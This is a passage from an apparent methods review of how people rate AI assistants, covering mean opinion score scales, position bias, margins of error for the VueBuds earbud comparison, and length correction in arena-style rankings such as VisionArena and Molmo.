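Mean opinion scores come from telephone engineering. Engineers had people listen to speech or hold a conversation over a phone line, then asked their opinion of the quality. The ITU standardised these tests in Recommendation P.800 (1996). Its recommendations BT.500 and P.910 cover similar tests for television and multimedia video, and P.808 adapts speech tests to crowd workers listening at home. Because nobody can inspect those workers' rooms or headphones, P.808 adds checks on their hearing and equipment, a training stage and trap questions with known answers.

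The VueBuds study took over the name and the five points, but not the usual words.

| Score | ITU quality scale | VueBuds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Excellent |
| 4 | Good | Very good |
| 3 | Fair | Good |
| 2 | Poor | Fair |
| 1 | Bad | Poor |

With ITU's labels, a "good" answer would get a 4 instead of a 3, so the overall scores of 3.33 and 3.32 would probably have been higher. The size of the increase is unknown because some raters pay more attention to the number than to the word. The choice of labels doesn't directly favour either device, but it makes the scores unsafe to compare with those from other studies.

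The VueBuds labels also distinguish less between bad answers. Three of the five are clearly favourable, and an inaccurate, confusing or unhelpful answer gets a 1, so a rater who follows the definitions can't rate one wrong answer below another. Counting six brushes instead of seven and calling cream soup "instant noodles" would both be "poor".

### Why the same number can mean different things

Kim and colleagues had everyone score both assistants, which largely cancels out the difference between harsh and generous raters. A harsh rater might give the two answers 1 and 3, and a generous one 3 and 5, but both report a gap of two points. This method doesn't help when some raters spread their scores more widely than others. A rater who uses 1 and 5 where another uses 2 and 4 has twice as much influence on the average gap. Song and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the error scores so that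 each annotator had the same average and spread.

Graded choices have the same weakness. In the HelpSteer3 data, annotators working through Scale AI most often called one answer "better", while those at a second company, Translated, mostly chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

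An answer's score can also depend on the answer shown beside it. The glasses' answer that there were "several" screws is vague, but it may have looked better beside the earbuds' incorrect "six". Kim and colleagues could have measured this effect by showing some raters each answer alone. Seeing a second answer can also help raters notice something they would have missed. Song and colleagues' annotators marked an error shared by two Chinese-to-English translations the same way about 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67.5% of the time when they saw them together.

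A score also depends on the other items in the test. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, a habit called range-equalising bias, so a voice rated 4 among poor voices may be rated 3 among good ones. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied this bias by repeating a listening test with fewer and fewer systems, keeping the better ones each time. If one item is far better than the rest, however, the low scores may bunch so closely that the other systems are hard to tell apart, according to *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017).

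*Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) concludes that researchers should treat a mean opinion score as a relative measure of quality, not an absolute one. Egocentric Co-Pilot's 4.70 and the earbuds' 3.33 are both out of 5, but they come from studies with different raters, tasks, labels and competing systems, so they do not show that Egocentric Co-Pilot is the better assistant.

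### The dispute over averaging

Averaging scores treats the step from "poor" to "fair" as equal to the step from "very good" to "excellent". Critics object that the labels only give an order. Suppose five raters all give answer A a 3, and give answer B scores of 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5. B wins by 3.2 to 3.0. If the raters see "poor" as far below everything else, the numbers 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 might represent the five labels better. With those numbers, the same ratings make A win by 4.0 to 3.3.

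An average can also hide disagreement among raters. In Minni and colleagues' study, two captions each averaged 2.38. Everyone gave one caption a score between 1 and 3, while six people gave the other a 1 or a 2 and the remaining two gave it a 5. The first caption is mediocre, but raters disagreed about whether the second was very good or nearly useless.

Defenders of averages say that averages are easy to understand, use every rating and usually give the same winner as more elaborate methods. They are right about the winner in one common case. If A has at least as large a share of ratings as B at "fair or better", "good or better" and every other cut-off, no spacing of the labels can put B ahead. This is easy to check if researchers publish how many people gave each score. If A leads at some cut-offs and B at others, as in the invented example above, researchers should say that the winner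 depends on the spacing. They can also fit a statistical model that estimates the spacing from the data, but this requires further assumptions.

### The margin of error around the VueBuds tie

The 74 raters and 17 scenes in the earbud study give 1,258 pairs of scores, if nobody skipped a question, but these pairs are not independent. All 74 people judged the same mistaken "six", for example, and another person's reaction to it is no evidence about a new scene. Treating the pairs as independent would make the result look too precise. If the gaps within pairs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error would be only about 0.08.

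Raters and scenes are both samples, the raters from everyone who might use the device and the scenes from everything they might ask about. The uncertainty in the average gap has a part for each:

variance of the average gap = S/17 + R/74 + E/(17 × 74).

S is the variance of the gap across scenes, R is the variance across raters in how much they favour one assistant overall, and E is the remaining variance. Recruiting a million raters would reduce the last two terms almost to zero but leave S/17 unchanged.

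Kim and colleagues do not report S, but three of their published figures can be used to calculate a minimum for it. This calculation is not in their paper. The 17 gaps average 0.01 in the earbuds' favour. The gap was +1.3 for the cold noodles and −2.8 for the paintbrushes, so the other 15 must add up to 17 × 0.01 − 1.3 + 2.8 = 1.67. Their spread is smallest if they are all equal, at about 0.11 each.

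- The squared distances from the average are 1.29² = 1.66 for the noodles, 2.81² = 7.90 for the brushes and 0.15 for the other 15 together, which adds up to 9.71.
- Dividing by 16 gives a variance of 0.61, so the standard deviation is 0.78.
- The standard error is 0.78/√17 = 0.19.
- With 17 scenes, the 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors each way, or 0.40 points.

The interval therefore runs from about −0.39 to +0.41 at the narrowest, though rounding in the published scores could bring the half-width down to 0.38. The true half-width is probably larger because the other 15 gaps were not identical. If they had a typical spread of 0.4 points, for example, it would be 0.45.

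The calculation assumes that the overall scores are plain averages of the 17 questions, that the scenes are independent random draws from the tasks of interest, and that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve. The last two assumptions are doubtful because the questionnaire reuses objects and the brushes are an extreme outlier. The sparkling water appears in three scenes, and the novel *Normal People*, the snack bar and the Spam appear in two each, so there are fewer than 17 independent tests. The interval also doesn't account for any taste that the 74 raters share, such as a dislike of answers that begin "The image shows", which would shift every gap in the same direction.

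Kim and colleagues conclude that the earbuds can match commercial smart glasses. That conclusion is wider than the 17 questions tested, so the scenes have to count as a sample. The study could fairly be read as being only about those 17 questions, in which case the S/17 term drops out and the margin is much narrower, but the result then covers only the 34 recorded answers.

With the individual ratings, the team could improve on this minimum. *JudgmentBench* used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data in groups instead of treating every judgement as independent. Resampling both the scenes and the raters would show how much the earbuds' lead varies with each.

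### Testing whether two assistants are equivalent

An interval that includes zero does not prove that two assistants are equally good. A test with only three scenes would nearly always produce such an interval, however different the assistants were. To support a claim of parity, researchers need an equivalence test. For this test, they must set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, before seeing the results.

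The usual method is to run two tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out the earbuds being worse than the glasses by the margin or more, and the other checks whether they rule out the earbuds being better by that much. If both succeed, the researchers can call the assistants equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between minus and plus the margin. For the earbuds, the narrowest possible 90% interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.34.

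| Margin | Does the narrowest 90% interval fit? |
|---|---|
| 0.25 points | No |
| 0.3 points | No |
| 0.5 points | Yes |

Kim and colleagues report no margin. They describe questions with gaps below 0.5 as comparable, but adopting that threshold now would mean choosing the margin that gives a pass. Half a point is also generous, because it is half the distance between "good" and "very good".

Researchers could set a better margin by running a small study beforehand. They could take a correct answer, introduce a fault that users would barely mind, such as one misspelt word, and measure how far the score drops. They could then require the two assistants' scores to differ by less than that drop.

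Even with the minimum spread calculated above, reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.2 points would take about 60 scenes instead of 17. The same 74 people could each score 17 scenes drawn at random from the 60, which would take them no longer than the original questionnaire.

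## Measured position bias in human raters

The earbuds finished 0.01 points ahead of the glasses, a lead that even a slight position bias could have produced. Whether it did depends on how strongly human raters favour one position. Researchers measure this preference by counting how often each position wins, showing people the same pair in both orders, or fitting a statistical model that includes position.

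### Counting wins by position

If answer order is random, the better answer should come first about half the time. Each position should then win about half of the comparisons that have a winner.

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, the second answer won 41.6% of tasks, the first won 36.5%, and the rest had no overall winner. The second answer therefore won 53.3% of the about 7,100 tasks with a winner. The 95% margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

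Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read last. They could not rule out the first explanation. The helpfulness scores also favour the second answer, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first, but either explanation would produce this pattern.

*PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in which people and AI models chose between two persuaders, has a similar problem. The correct choice came second in most of the examples that people saw, so a person who often chose the second option may have been right rather than biased.

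*VisionArena* includes 30,000 votes from a website where visitors question two unnamed vision-language models about a picture. The site picks the models at random.

| Vote | Count |
|---|---|
| First answer better | 9,513 |
| Second answer better | 9,489 |
| Both bad | 5,796 |
| Tie | 5,202 |

The first answer won 9,513 of the 19,002 decided votes, or 50.06%. The standard error is √(0.25/19,002), about 0.36 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 49.4% to 50.8%. The interval should be a little wider if some visitors voted many times, but on average these visitors had almost no position bias.

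The option to call a tie may have reduced position bias. Visitors who saw no difference could say so, whereas the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had to pick a winner, and position can easily sway a reluctant choice.

Raters can also have opposite biases that average to zero. Suppose that half of all visitors pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. The first answer will win 50% of the votes, although every visitor is biased. With thousands of visitors this does little harm, but a panel of four could easily include three who favour the same side.

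*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 94 volunteers saw pairs of photographs of people and chose the older person in each pair, making 14,011 comparisons in all. The researchers' method flagged 17 volunteers as biased, 11 towards the left and 6 towards the right. One chose the left picture all 63 times, and another chose the right picture all 30 times. Most of the 17 were less extreme, and Xu and colleagues think such people judge normally when the difference is clear but click their usual side when they are tired or unsure.

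The method also compares each person's choices with everyone else's, because people can repeatedly choose the same side for legitimate reasons. In a second experiment, people judged which of two texts was harder to read, and two of them chose the left text all six times. The method did not flag the one who agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs, but it flagged the other, who agreed on only three. The researchers set the method so that about 10% of the people it flags should be false alarms.

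In a third experiment, on image quality, Xu and colleagues examined the comparisons for one picture. All 20 people flagged there favored the left side, and 13 of them had never chosen the right. This happened because the form had the left button selected by default, so a lazy worker could submit it without making a choice. A rating form can avoid this problem by starting with neither button selected.

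People may also accept the first option without reading the second. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other in random order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused its records but kept only cases in which the programmer had accepted the second suggestion, since those programmers had probably looked at both. This is a reasonable way to find careful choices, but the remaining records can't be used to measure position bias because the second suggestion was accepted in all of them.

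### Why close comparisons are the most vulnerable

Market researchers studied position bias in the 1950s with products such as stockings and whisky. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) reviewed their work and analysed a much larger commercial test of ten chewing gums. In shopping malls across the United States, 8,000 people each chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited, chewed another, and then said which they liked better. Each gum came first as often as second.

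When the gums came without wrappers, 63.4% of people preferred the first one, compared with 58.2% when the brand names were visible. Hunt had predicted this difference, reasoning that people rely more on irrelevant cues when they know less about the products. Hiding the names of two AI assistants may likewise strengthen position bias. Blinding is still worth doing, but it makes balancing the answer order more important.

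The bias was smaller when people judged a particular property of the gum, which may be easier than judging overall liking. In the test without wrappers, only 54.6% called the first gum sweeter and 54.3% called it softer. Women were somewhat more likely than men to prefer the first gum (62.6% against 58.1%).

The first product does not always benefit from its position. Hunt describes a 1972 review of 463 product tests, in which the first product led by at least two percentage points in 145 tests and the second did so in 165. In the other 153, neither product led by that much. The review did not give sample sizes, so many of the leads may have been due to chance, but the results clearly show no general rule that the first product wins.

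In a 1956 whisky experiment by Mitchell, also in Hunt's review, people favoured the first sample more as the two samples became more alike. The four pairs ranged from very different whiskies to two samples of the same one, and the bias was strongest for the identical pair. In a separate test, it disappeared when people tasted another whisky beforehand. A practice question might likewise reduce the bias in people rating AI answers, but the whisky result could be peculiar to taste.

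In studies of both images and text, position bias was stronger when the options were similar. For *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), people chose which of several space telescope images most resembled a reference image. They favoured the images nearest to the reference on the page, especially when the candidates closely resembled one another. This had little effect on the final results because the same images appeared in every column on different pages. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, most of the second answer's advantage came from weak preferences. Annotators rated the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, a difference of 3.7 points out of the total 5.1-point gap.

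This matters for the earbud study because most gaps between the two assistants were small. The chewing gum figures are a poor guide to the size of any bias, since a person can't taste two gums at once but can look back and forth between two answers on a screen. The VisionArena votes are a closer match because they concern answers about pictures, and they show almost no average bias. But the VisionArena voters had asked the questions themselves, so they may have read the answers more carefully than people filling in a form.

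### Showing people the same pair twice

A swap test can reveal biases that cancel out in a total count. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran one with 75 experienced crowd workers. Each worker judged 15 pairs of AI-written answers in both orders. The worker saw the question and a reference answer, opened System A's answer and then System B's, and chose the more coherent one, with no option for a tie.

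The researchers counted a choice as order-driven if the worker picked the same position in both orders, and so a different answer each time. They report 20% for people, which seems to cover only the position with the higher share. In the accompanying note, they call it the worst performance, and the figure beside it for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, covers only the first position. If so, workers changed their verdict on between 20% and 40% of pairs.

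This much inconsistency may have little to do with position. A rater who chose by coin toss would pick the first position both times in 25% of pairs and the second both times in another 25%. Koo and colleagues used simulated random choices to set their threshold, and people were below it. Attentive raters also sometimes change their choice on a close pair. If a rater with no position bias picks answer A with probability p each time, whatever the order, the chance of picking the first position both times is p(1 − p), because the rater must choose A once and B once. The chance of picking the second position both times is the same.

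With p = 0.72, each of these chances is about 20%, so an unbiased rater who prefers the same answer 72% of the time would produce the published figure. To find the bias, researchers need to compare how often people choose each position both times. If people choose the first position twice in 20% of pairs and the second twice in 19%, they are mostly wavering. If the figures are 20% and 2%, they strongly favour the first position. Koo and colleagues give only a single figure for people, so readers cannot make this comparison.

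*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in several languages, found human raters much more consistent. The study repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. The task may have been easier, and raters did not have to pick a winner. When both answers contained made-up information, raters chose one of them in only 53% of cases. A verdict of "neither" is easy to repeat, so a form that allows it will tend to produce more consistent results.

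To measure how often raters change their minds for reasons other than order, researchers can also repeat some pairs in the same order. If raters change their minds on 15% of these pairs and 25% of reversed pairs, the extra 10 percentage points probably come from position. *Measuring Simple Preferences* similarly uses repeated comparisons in blind product tests to separate real preferences from guesses. It also covers triangle tests, in which people get three samples, two of them identical, and try to pick the different one. Guesses are right a third of the time, so only a higher success rate shows that people can tell the products apart.

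AI judges can show far more position bias than people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested pairs in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first position both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more even, with 68 pairs for the second position and 38 for the first. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that had to choose among several images picked the first one 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread, and changing the order changed its choice on 54% of prompts.

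### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

Let b be the difference in strength between answers A and B. To include position in the Bradley-Terry model, add a term a that helps whichever answer comes first:

P(A wins when A is first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + a)))

P(A wins when A is second) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b − a)))

Raters favour the first answer when a is positive and the second when a is negative. For example, if b = 0.5 and a = 1, A is somewhat better and raters strongly favour the first answer.

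| Order | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 81.8% |
| A always second | 37.8% |
| Each order half the time | 59.8% |
| Any order, if people had no position bias | 62.2% |

A's answer is better, but it loses badly if it always comes second. Balancing the order puts A back in the lead, but with a win rate of 59.8% instead of 62.2%. In a test that uses scores, balancing would completely cancel a fixed bonus for the first answer. Win rates can't rise above 100%, so A gains less from coming first than it loses from coming second.

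If the model is right, the better answer will always stay ahead in a balanced test. When A comes first, it has an advantage of b + a, where b is its lead in quality and a is the benefit of coming first. When B comes first, its advantage is a − b. If b is positive, A does better from the first position than B does, so A must win more than half of the comparisons overall. A stronger position bias narrows this lead without reversing it. With a = 3, A would win only 52.3% of comparisons, and a small study could easily miss that lead.

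*Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984) similarly argues that rotating the options in a survey does not eliminate position bias. Combining the two answer orders shrinks the estimated strength difference, but researchers can correct for this if they record which answer came first in every comparison. The log odds are 1.5 for the win rate of 81.8% in one order and −0.5 for the 37.8% in the other. Their average, 0.5, is the strength difference b, and half the distance between them, 1, is the position effect a. Fitting the ordinary model to the combined win rate of 59.8% would give a strength difference of only 0.40.

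Most people are probably less biased than a = 1 implies. If the chewing gums in each pair were equally good, the 63.4% preference for the first gum corresponds to a = 0.55. The same calculation gives about −0.13 for HelpSteer2-Preference, even if position explains the whole gap, and almost zero for VisionArena. With a = 0.55, a balanced test would show a win rate of 61.4% instead of 62.2%. With a = −0.13, the win rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The main reason to balance the order is therefore to avoid declaring the wrong winner, and correcting the win rate afterwards matters much less.

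### Estimating each person's bias

A single value of a treats everyone alike, which can't be right when some people favour the left and others the right. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed a model called factorBT that estimates each worker's bias separately. It assumes that a worker judges some comparisons on their merits and lets irrelevant features decide the rest. With position as the only such feature, the model is

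P(worker k prefers i to j) = q_k × f(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_k) × f(x × r_k),

where f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The strengths of the two items are s_i and s_j, and q_k is the share of comparisons that the worker judges on their merits. For the rest, r_k is the worker's sensitivity to position, and x is 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.

Suppose a worker judges 80% of comparisons on their merits and picks the left item in 90% of the others. If A is better than B by 0.5, as before, the worker chooses A 67.8% of the time when it is on the left and 51.8% when it is on the right. The average is 59.8%, the same as for a = 1 above, although position affects this worker much less. A balanced win rate therefore doesn't measure how biased workers are.

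The two models also describe different behaviour. In factorBT, position affects a worker equally often whether the two items are nearly identical or obviously different, which fits someone who clicks without looking. In the other model, which adds *a* to the strength difference, position matters most in close comparisons, as it did with the whiskies. A real group may include both kinds of rater.

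Bugakova and colleagues first tested factorBT on data from 624 workers, who made 13,856 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. It ranked the texts more accurately than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and the other methods they tried. As they added simulated workers who always chose the first text, eventually matching the number of real workers, only factorBT's accuracy held steady.

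They also used pages of search results, which are closer to the problem of recognisable assistants. Workers on a platform run by Yandex, a Russian search company, compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth for the same search, so Google should have won easily. The names were hidden, but some workers could recognise Yandex's design and tended to favour it. As the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the left page, only factorBT and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model kept Google ahead throughout.

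In another test, Yandex should have won because the researchers had spoiled Google's search, for example by shortening "Tom and Jerry" to "Tom". This time half of the simulated workers always chose the left side and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT still picked the right winner, but it was less stable than CrowdBT, an older method that estimates how reliable each worker is without modelling position. Bugakova and colleagues say this case needs further study.

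FactorBT is better at correcting a ranking than at estimating individual raters' biases. In a simulation where each worker made about 40 comparisons, its estimates of the items' strengths correlated at 0.92 with the true values. Its estimates of workers' sensitivity to each of two irrelevant features correlated at only 0.50 and 0.47. The 74 people in the earbud study rated 17 pairs each, so estimates of their individual biases would probably be even less accurate.

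### Choosing how to vary the order

The best choice depends on the number of raters and what the survey software can do. The table assumes a study the size of the earbud study, with 74 raters and 17 questions, in which every rater adds 0.2 points to the first answer's rating. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the error that position bias leaves in the difference between the two assistants' ratings.

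| Method | Typical error on one question | Typical error overall | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each rater on each question | 0.02 | 0.006 | Software that can shuffle answers |
| Toss a coin once per question | 0.20 | 0.05 | None |
| Counterbalance exactly across raters | 0 | 0 | Two versions of the form |
| Show every rater both orders | 0 | 0 | Twice as many ratings |

Tossing a coin once per question to set the answer order is the worst method, because recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the error from position bias. It may be tolerable in a study with hundreds of questions, where the errors largely cancel out in the overall average, but the result for any single question is still unreliable.

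A separate coin toss for each rater and question is good enough for most studies, and easy to do online, where software can shuffle the answers and record the order. Exact counterbalancing matters more with few raters. With four raters, separate tosses give everyone the same order on one question in eight.

The zeros for exact counterbalancing depend on all raters having the same position bias. If their biases differ, the raters who see A first may by chance be more biased than those who see B first, which leaves a small error. Showing every rater both orders removes this error too, because each rater's bias then helps both answers equally.

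Raters may also remember a repeated pair. A rater who recognises the two answers may repeat the earlier verdict to seem consistent, which would hide a bias that affected the first verdict. Others may get bored and stop reading. Koo and colleagues' workers saw every pair twice within a set of 30, so memory could have made them look more consistent than they were. A long gap between the two showings should help, ideally filled with other questions.

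Repeating only a few pairs, as *PARIKSHA* did, is a sensible compromise. If each of the 74 raters in the earbud study had seen two questions again with the answers in reverse order, the study would have had 148 swap tests with about 12% more ratings. That would be enough to reveal a severe bias, but not a slight one.

A balanced study can measure its average position bias without repeating any ratings, by comparing the scores of all the answers that came first with the scores of all those that came second. Each assistant supplies half of each group, so a difference between the groups can't come from one assistant being better. Most studies that saved the answer order could report this bias without extra work.

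In the earbud study, two versions of the form would have been enough to balance the order. The first could show the earbuds' answer first for about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the second could reverse every pair. Thirty-seven people would fill in each version. Mixing the positions within a form matters because raters who always saw the earbuds' answer as A would soon learn that A was the assistant that kept mentioning "the image".

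## VisionArena, Vibe-Eval and Molmo: ranking many models on shared images

Ranking twenty models takes thousands of votes. Researchers usually ask people which of two models gave the better answer about the same image file, then combine the votes from many pairs of models. Using the same file removes differences between cameras, but a model's rank can still depend on which images are chosen, who judges the answers, how researchers count ties and whether they correct for answer length.

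### Votes from visitors

*VisionArena* (2025) contains conversations collected between February and September 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could question AI models without registering. Visitors who uploaded a picture with their first message got answers from two unnamed models and could vote on them. The 30,000 votes came from 14,031 people, about two each, and covered 17 models.

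Visitors chose the pictures, so the ranking reflects what they wanted to ask. The researchers think most of the site's users worked in technical fields. They found many questions about homework, diagrams, paintings and jokes, and acknowledge that medical questions and visual assistance are underrepresented. They removed pictures showing human faces before releasing the data. Someone choosing smart glasses would probably ask different questions.

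Both models in a vote were given the same picture, but the picture changed from vote to vote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 6,743 votes and Phi 3 Vision in only 663, and some pairs of models were never compared directly. The Bradley-Terry model can still rank those pairs using their results against common opponents. This works well if every model gets a similar mix of easy and hard pictures, which is likely with thousands of votes and less certain with 663.

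The researchers recorded which answer came first but did not estimate the effect of position. This omission probably made little difference, since each position won almost exactly half of the votes that picked a winner. They also did not explain how they handled the 10,998 votes for "tie" or "both bad", 37% of the total.

WildVision, the similar site that Lu and colleagues built, reveals the models' names after each vote. This satisfies visitors' curiosity, but they also learn each model's writing style, so a regular visitor's later votes may be less blind than the first. Of the site's 8,076 votes, 1,440 (18%) were not anonymous at all, and a ranking of model quality should exclude them.

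Visitors to WildVision can also give a reason for their vote. In one printed example, a visitor asked about the English words on a picture of a piece of fish, and began the reason by noting that both models read the text correctly. Without that comment, someone could mistake the vote for evidence that one model reads better.

### Visitors and experts

To check the quality of the votes, *VisionArena* had four PhD students judge some of the same conversations. Three of them labelled a set of 100.

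| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and experts | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Experts with each other | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Two people who picked winners by coin toss would agree half the time, so 0.72 is well above chance but far from perfect. Visitors agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. With only 100 conversations, each figure could be off by about nine percentage points, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.77 may be due to chance.

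Visitors and experts agreed more on rankings than on single votes. Model strengths computed from 516 expert labels had a correlation of 0.88 with those computed from visitors' votes. Combining many votes into one score partly cancels out individual disagreements, but it does not remove preferences that visitors and experts share. If both groups like long answers, they will agree with each other and both will overrate the wordiest models.

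### Correcting for length

Style control is an attempt to remove that kind of preference from the ranking. It adds features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))).

As before, b_i and b_j are the models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, normalised to a common scale. Each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Fitting estimates the strengths and the γ values together, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length of its answers would predict.

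Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.27 across all questions, compared with 0.05 for bold type, −0.02 for lists and −0.01 for headings. The length coefficient also varied a good deal by type of question.

| Kind of question | Length coefficient |
|---|---|
| Describing a picture (captioning) | 0.46 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 |
| Humour | 0.30 |
| Reading text | 0.25 |
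| Diagrams | 0.20 |
| Coding | 0.20 |
| Homework | 0.19 |
| Identifying objects, places or people | 0.17 |

If two models are equally strong but one writes answers that are longer by one unit of the normalised scale, a coefficient of 0.27 means that the wordier model wins 57% of the votes. For captions, it wins 61%. On the chess-style scale these rankings use, this advantage is about 47 points overall and 80 points for captions.

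The researchers suspect that length counts most for captions because most models can describe a picture's main contents. Visitors called both answers bad in 11% of captioning votes, compared with 31% of homework votes. When both answers are acceptable, visitors may decide by style.

Before style control, InternVL2, an open model from China, ranked ninth of the 17 models, the highest of any open model, and seventh for captions. Its answers averaged 515 tokens on a separate set of 500 test questions, the most of any of the 16 models tested, compared with 316 for GPT-4o and 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. With style control, InternVL2 fell in most categories and Claude 3 Haiku rose.

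InternVL2 was narrowly in ninth place with 1046 points, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet with 1042. A four-point lead means winning 50.6% of the votes between the two models, and it would take about 29,000 such votes just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the lead. The next three models had about 1000 points, so losing 47 points would bring InternVL2 level with them if their scores did not change.

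The researchers attribute InternVL2's high rating "largely" to response style "rather than model capability". Style control can't fully support that conclusion, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. A model that reads five ingredients on a label will usually write more than one that reads two. If voters prefer the fuller list, the regression's length coefficient rises, and every long answer then gets less credit, including those that were better because they contained more correct information.

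Estimating each model's strength in the regression only partly solves this problem. It prevents a strong model's general quality from appearing as an effect of length. But the same model may write more on the questions it understands best, and the regression still can't distinguish a preference for extra words from a preference for extra facts. Researchers could separate the two by padding some answers without adding information, shortening others without removing any, and measuring how the votes change.

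*VisionArena* counts the named things in each answer, such as people and places. The coefficient for this count was 0.13 overall and 0.25 for questions that asked the model to identify something, where users often want a precise name. Reporting such a coefficient is better than subtracting it from the score. The count includes names whether or not they are correct.

Style control can also remove too little. It corrects only for measured features, so a friendly tone or a habit of opening with "The image shows" can still affect the score. Publishing both rankings makes sense because the ordinary one estimates which answers people prefer as written, while the corrected one estimates which they would prefer if the measured features were equal.

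*MONET* (2026) found a similar pattern when people chose between two captions of the same picture. The longer captions from Gemini and InternVL3-8B did better than the original captions and those from Florence-2, a smaller model. People had instructions to check whether a caption mentioned things not in the picture, so they considered more than length, but the result does not show how much of the advantage came from useful detail.

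### Hired raters

Visitors decide what to ask and how carefully to vote. Researchers who hire raters can control both, and can also ask many people about the same pictures.

In *Vibe-Eval*, Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on 269 questions about pictures. They worked at Reka, which had three of its own models in the test, and paid an outside firm to supply the raters. Each rater saw the picture, the question, a reference answer written by the Reka team, and answers from four unnamed models picked at random. The rater answered several questions about each response, including how accurate it was, and the researchers worked out preferences from those replies. Four answers form six pairs, so the study's roughly 20,000 preferences came from about 3,300 sets of answers.

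The researchers tried asking raters to rank the four answers directly, but found that people then made arbitrary choices instead of calling a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, left out ties to make annotators look more closely.

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, which ranked Molmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, against other models. About 870 people gave more than 325,000 ratings of 27 models, using 15,000 image-question pairs. The questions fell into ten categories of roughly 1,500 each, including counting, captions, charts, documents and homework. Raters saw two answers, labelled only as model A and model B, and could choose either one, "both good", "both bad" or "I don't know".

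The studies are uneven in what they report about their rules.

| Study | Order of the answers | Ties | What raters saw or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VisionArena* | Models picked at random; no rule given for which comes first | "Tie" and "both bad" offered; no rule given for counting them | Judged answers to their own question |
| Lu and colleagues | Left won 2,932 votes and right 2,839 | Half of the ties went to each side | Voted for the better answer and could give reasons |
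| Padlewski and colleagues | No rule given for the four answers | Ties and the weakest preferences dropped | Saw a reference answer and judged each response in turn |
| Deitke and colleagues | No rule given | "Both good" and "both bad" offered; "I don't know" dropped | Compared two unnamed answers |

None of the four gives the full wording of its instructions to raters. At most, they quote single questions or button labels, so it is hard to know whether raters who disliked a long answer were supposed to mark it down. *VueBuds* is clearer, since its printed form told raters to ignore length.

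The missing order rules matter most for the test with four answers. A rater who reads four long responses in a row may get tired by the last one, or may judge the second more harshly after an excellent first. The researchers may well have randomised the order, but they don't report it. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which had people compare AI-generated videos, reports in one sentence that it randomised the sides, balanced the pairs of systems across tasks, and hid the systems' names and the AI judges' scores from raters.

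The Molmo study may have shown each pair of models about equally often in both orders, but this is only an inference from the totals. It reports about 450 ratings for each pair. However, 27 models form 351 pairs, so 325,000 ratings would give each pair about 926. The published figure fits if the study counted "A first, B second" and "B first, A second" as separate pairs.

### What a reference answer fixes

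Some answers, such as translations from Korean, are impossible for most raters to check by looking at the picture, and others are tedious to check. One Vibe-Eval question is about the length of a pair of scissors pictured lying along a measuring tape. Reka's own model answered 20 centimetres, on the reasoning that the tape started at zero. A rater can see the mistake in seconds with the reference, which gives the scissors' position on the tape as about 113 to 130 centimetres and their length as about 17 centimetres.

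A reference answer also makes it easier to give partial credit. When asked to count pillows by colour, Reka's model reported three yellow, one red and one orange. There were actually four yellow pillows, but the other two counts were right, and an AI judge with the reference gave the response 3 out of 5.

However, Padlewski and colleagues found that annotators naturally tend to rely too much on the reference when questions are hard. An answer that shares the reference's wording or steps then looks better than an equally good one that doesn't. Their references often include the reasoning as well as the result, which may favour models that also give long explanations.

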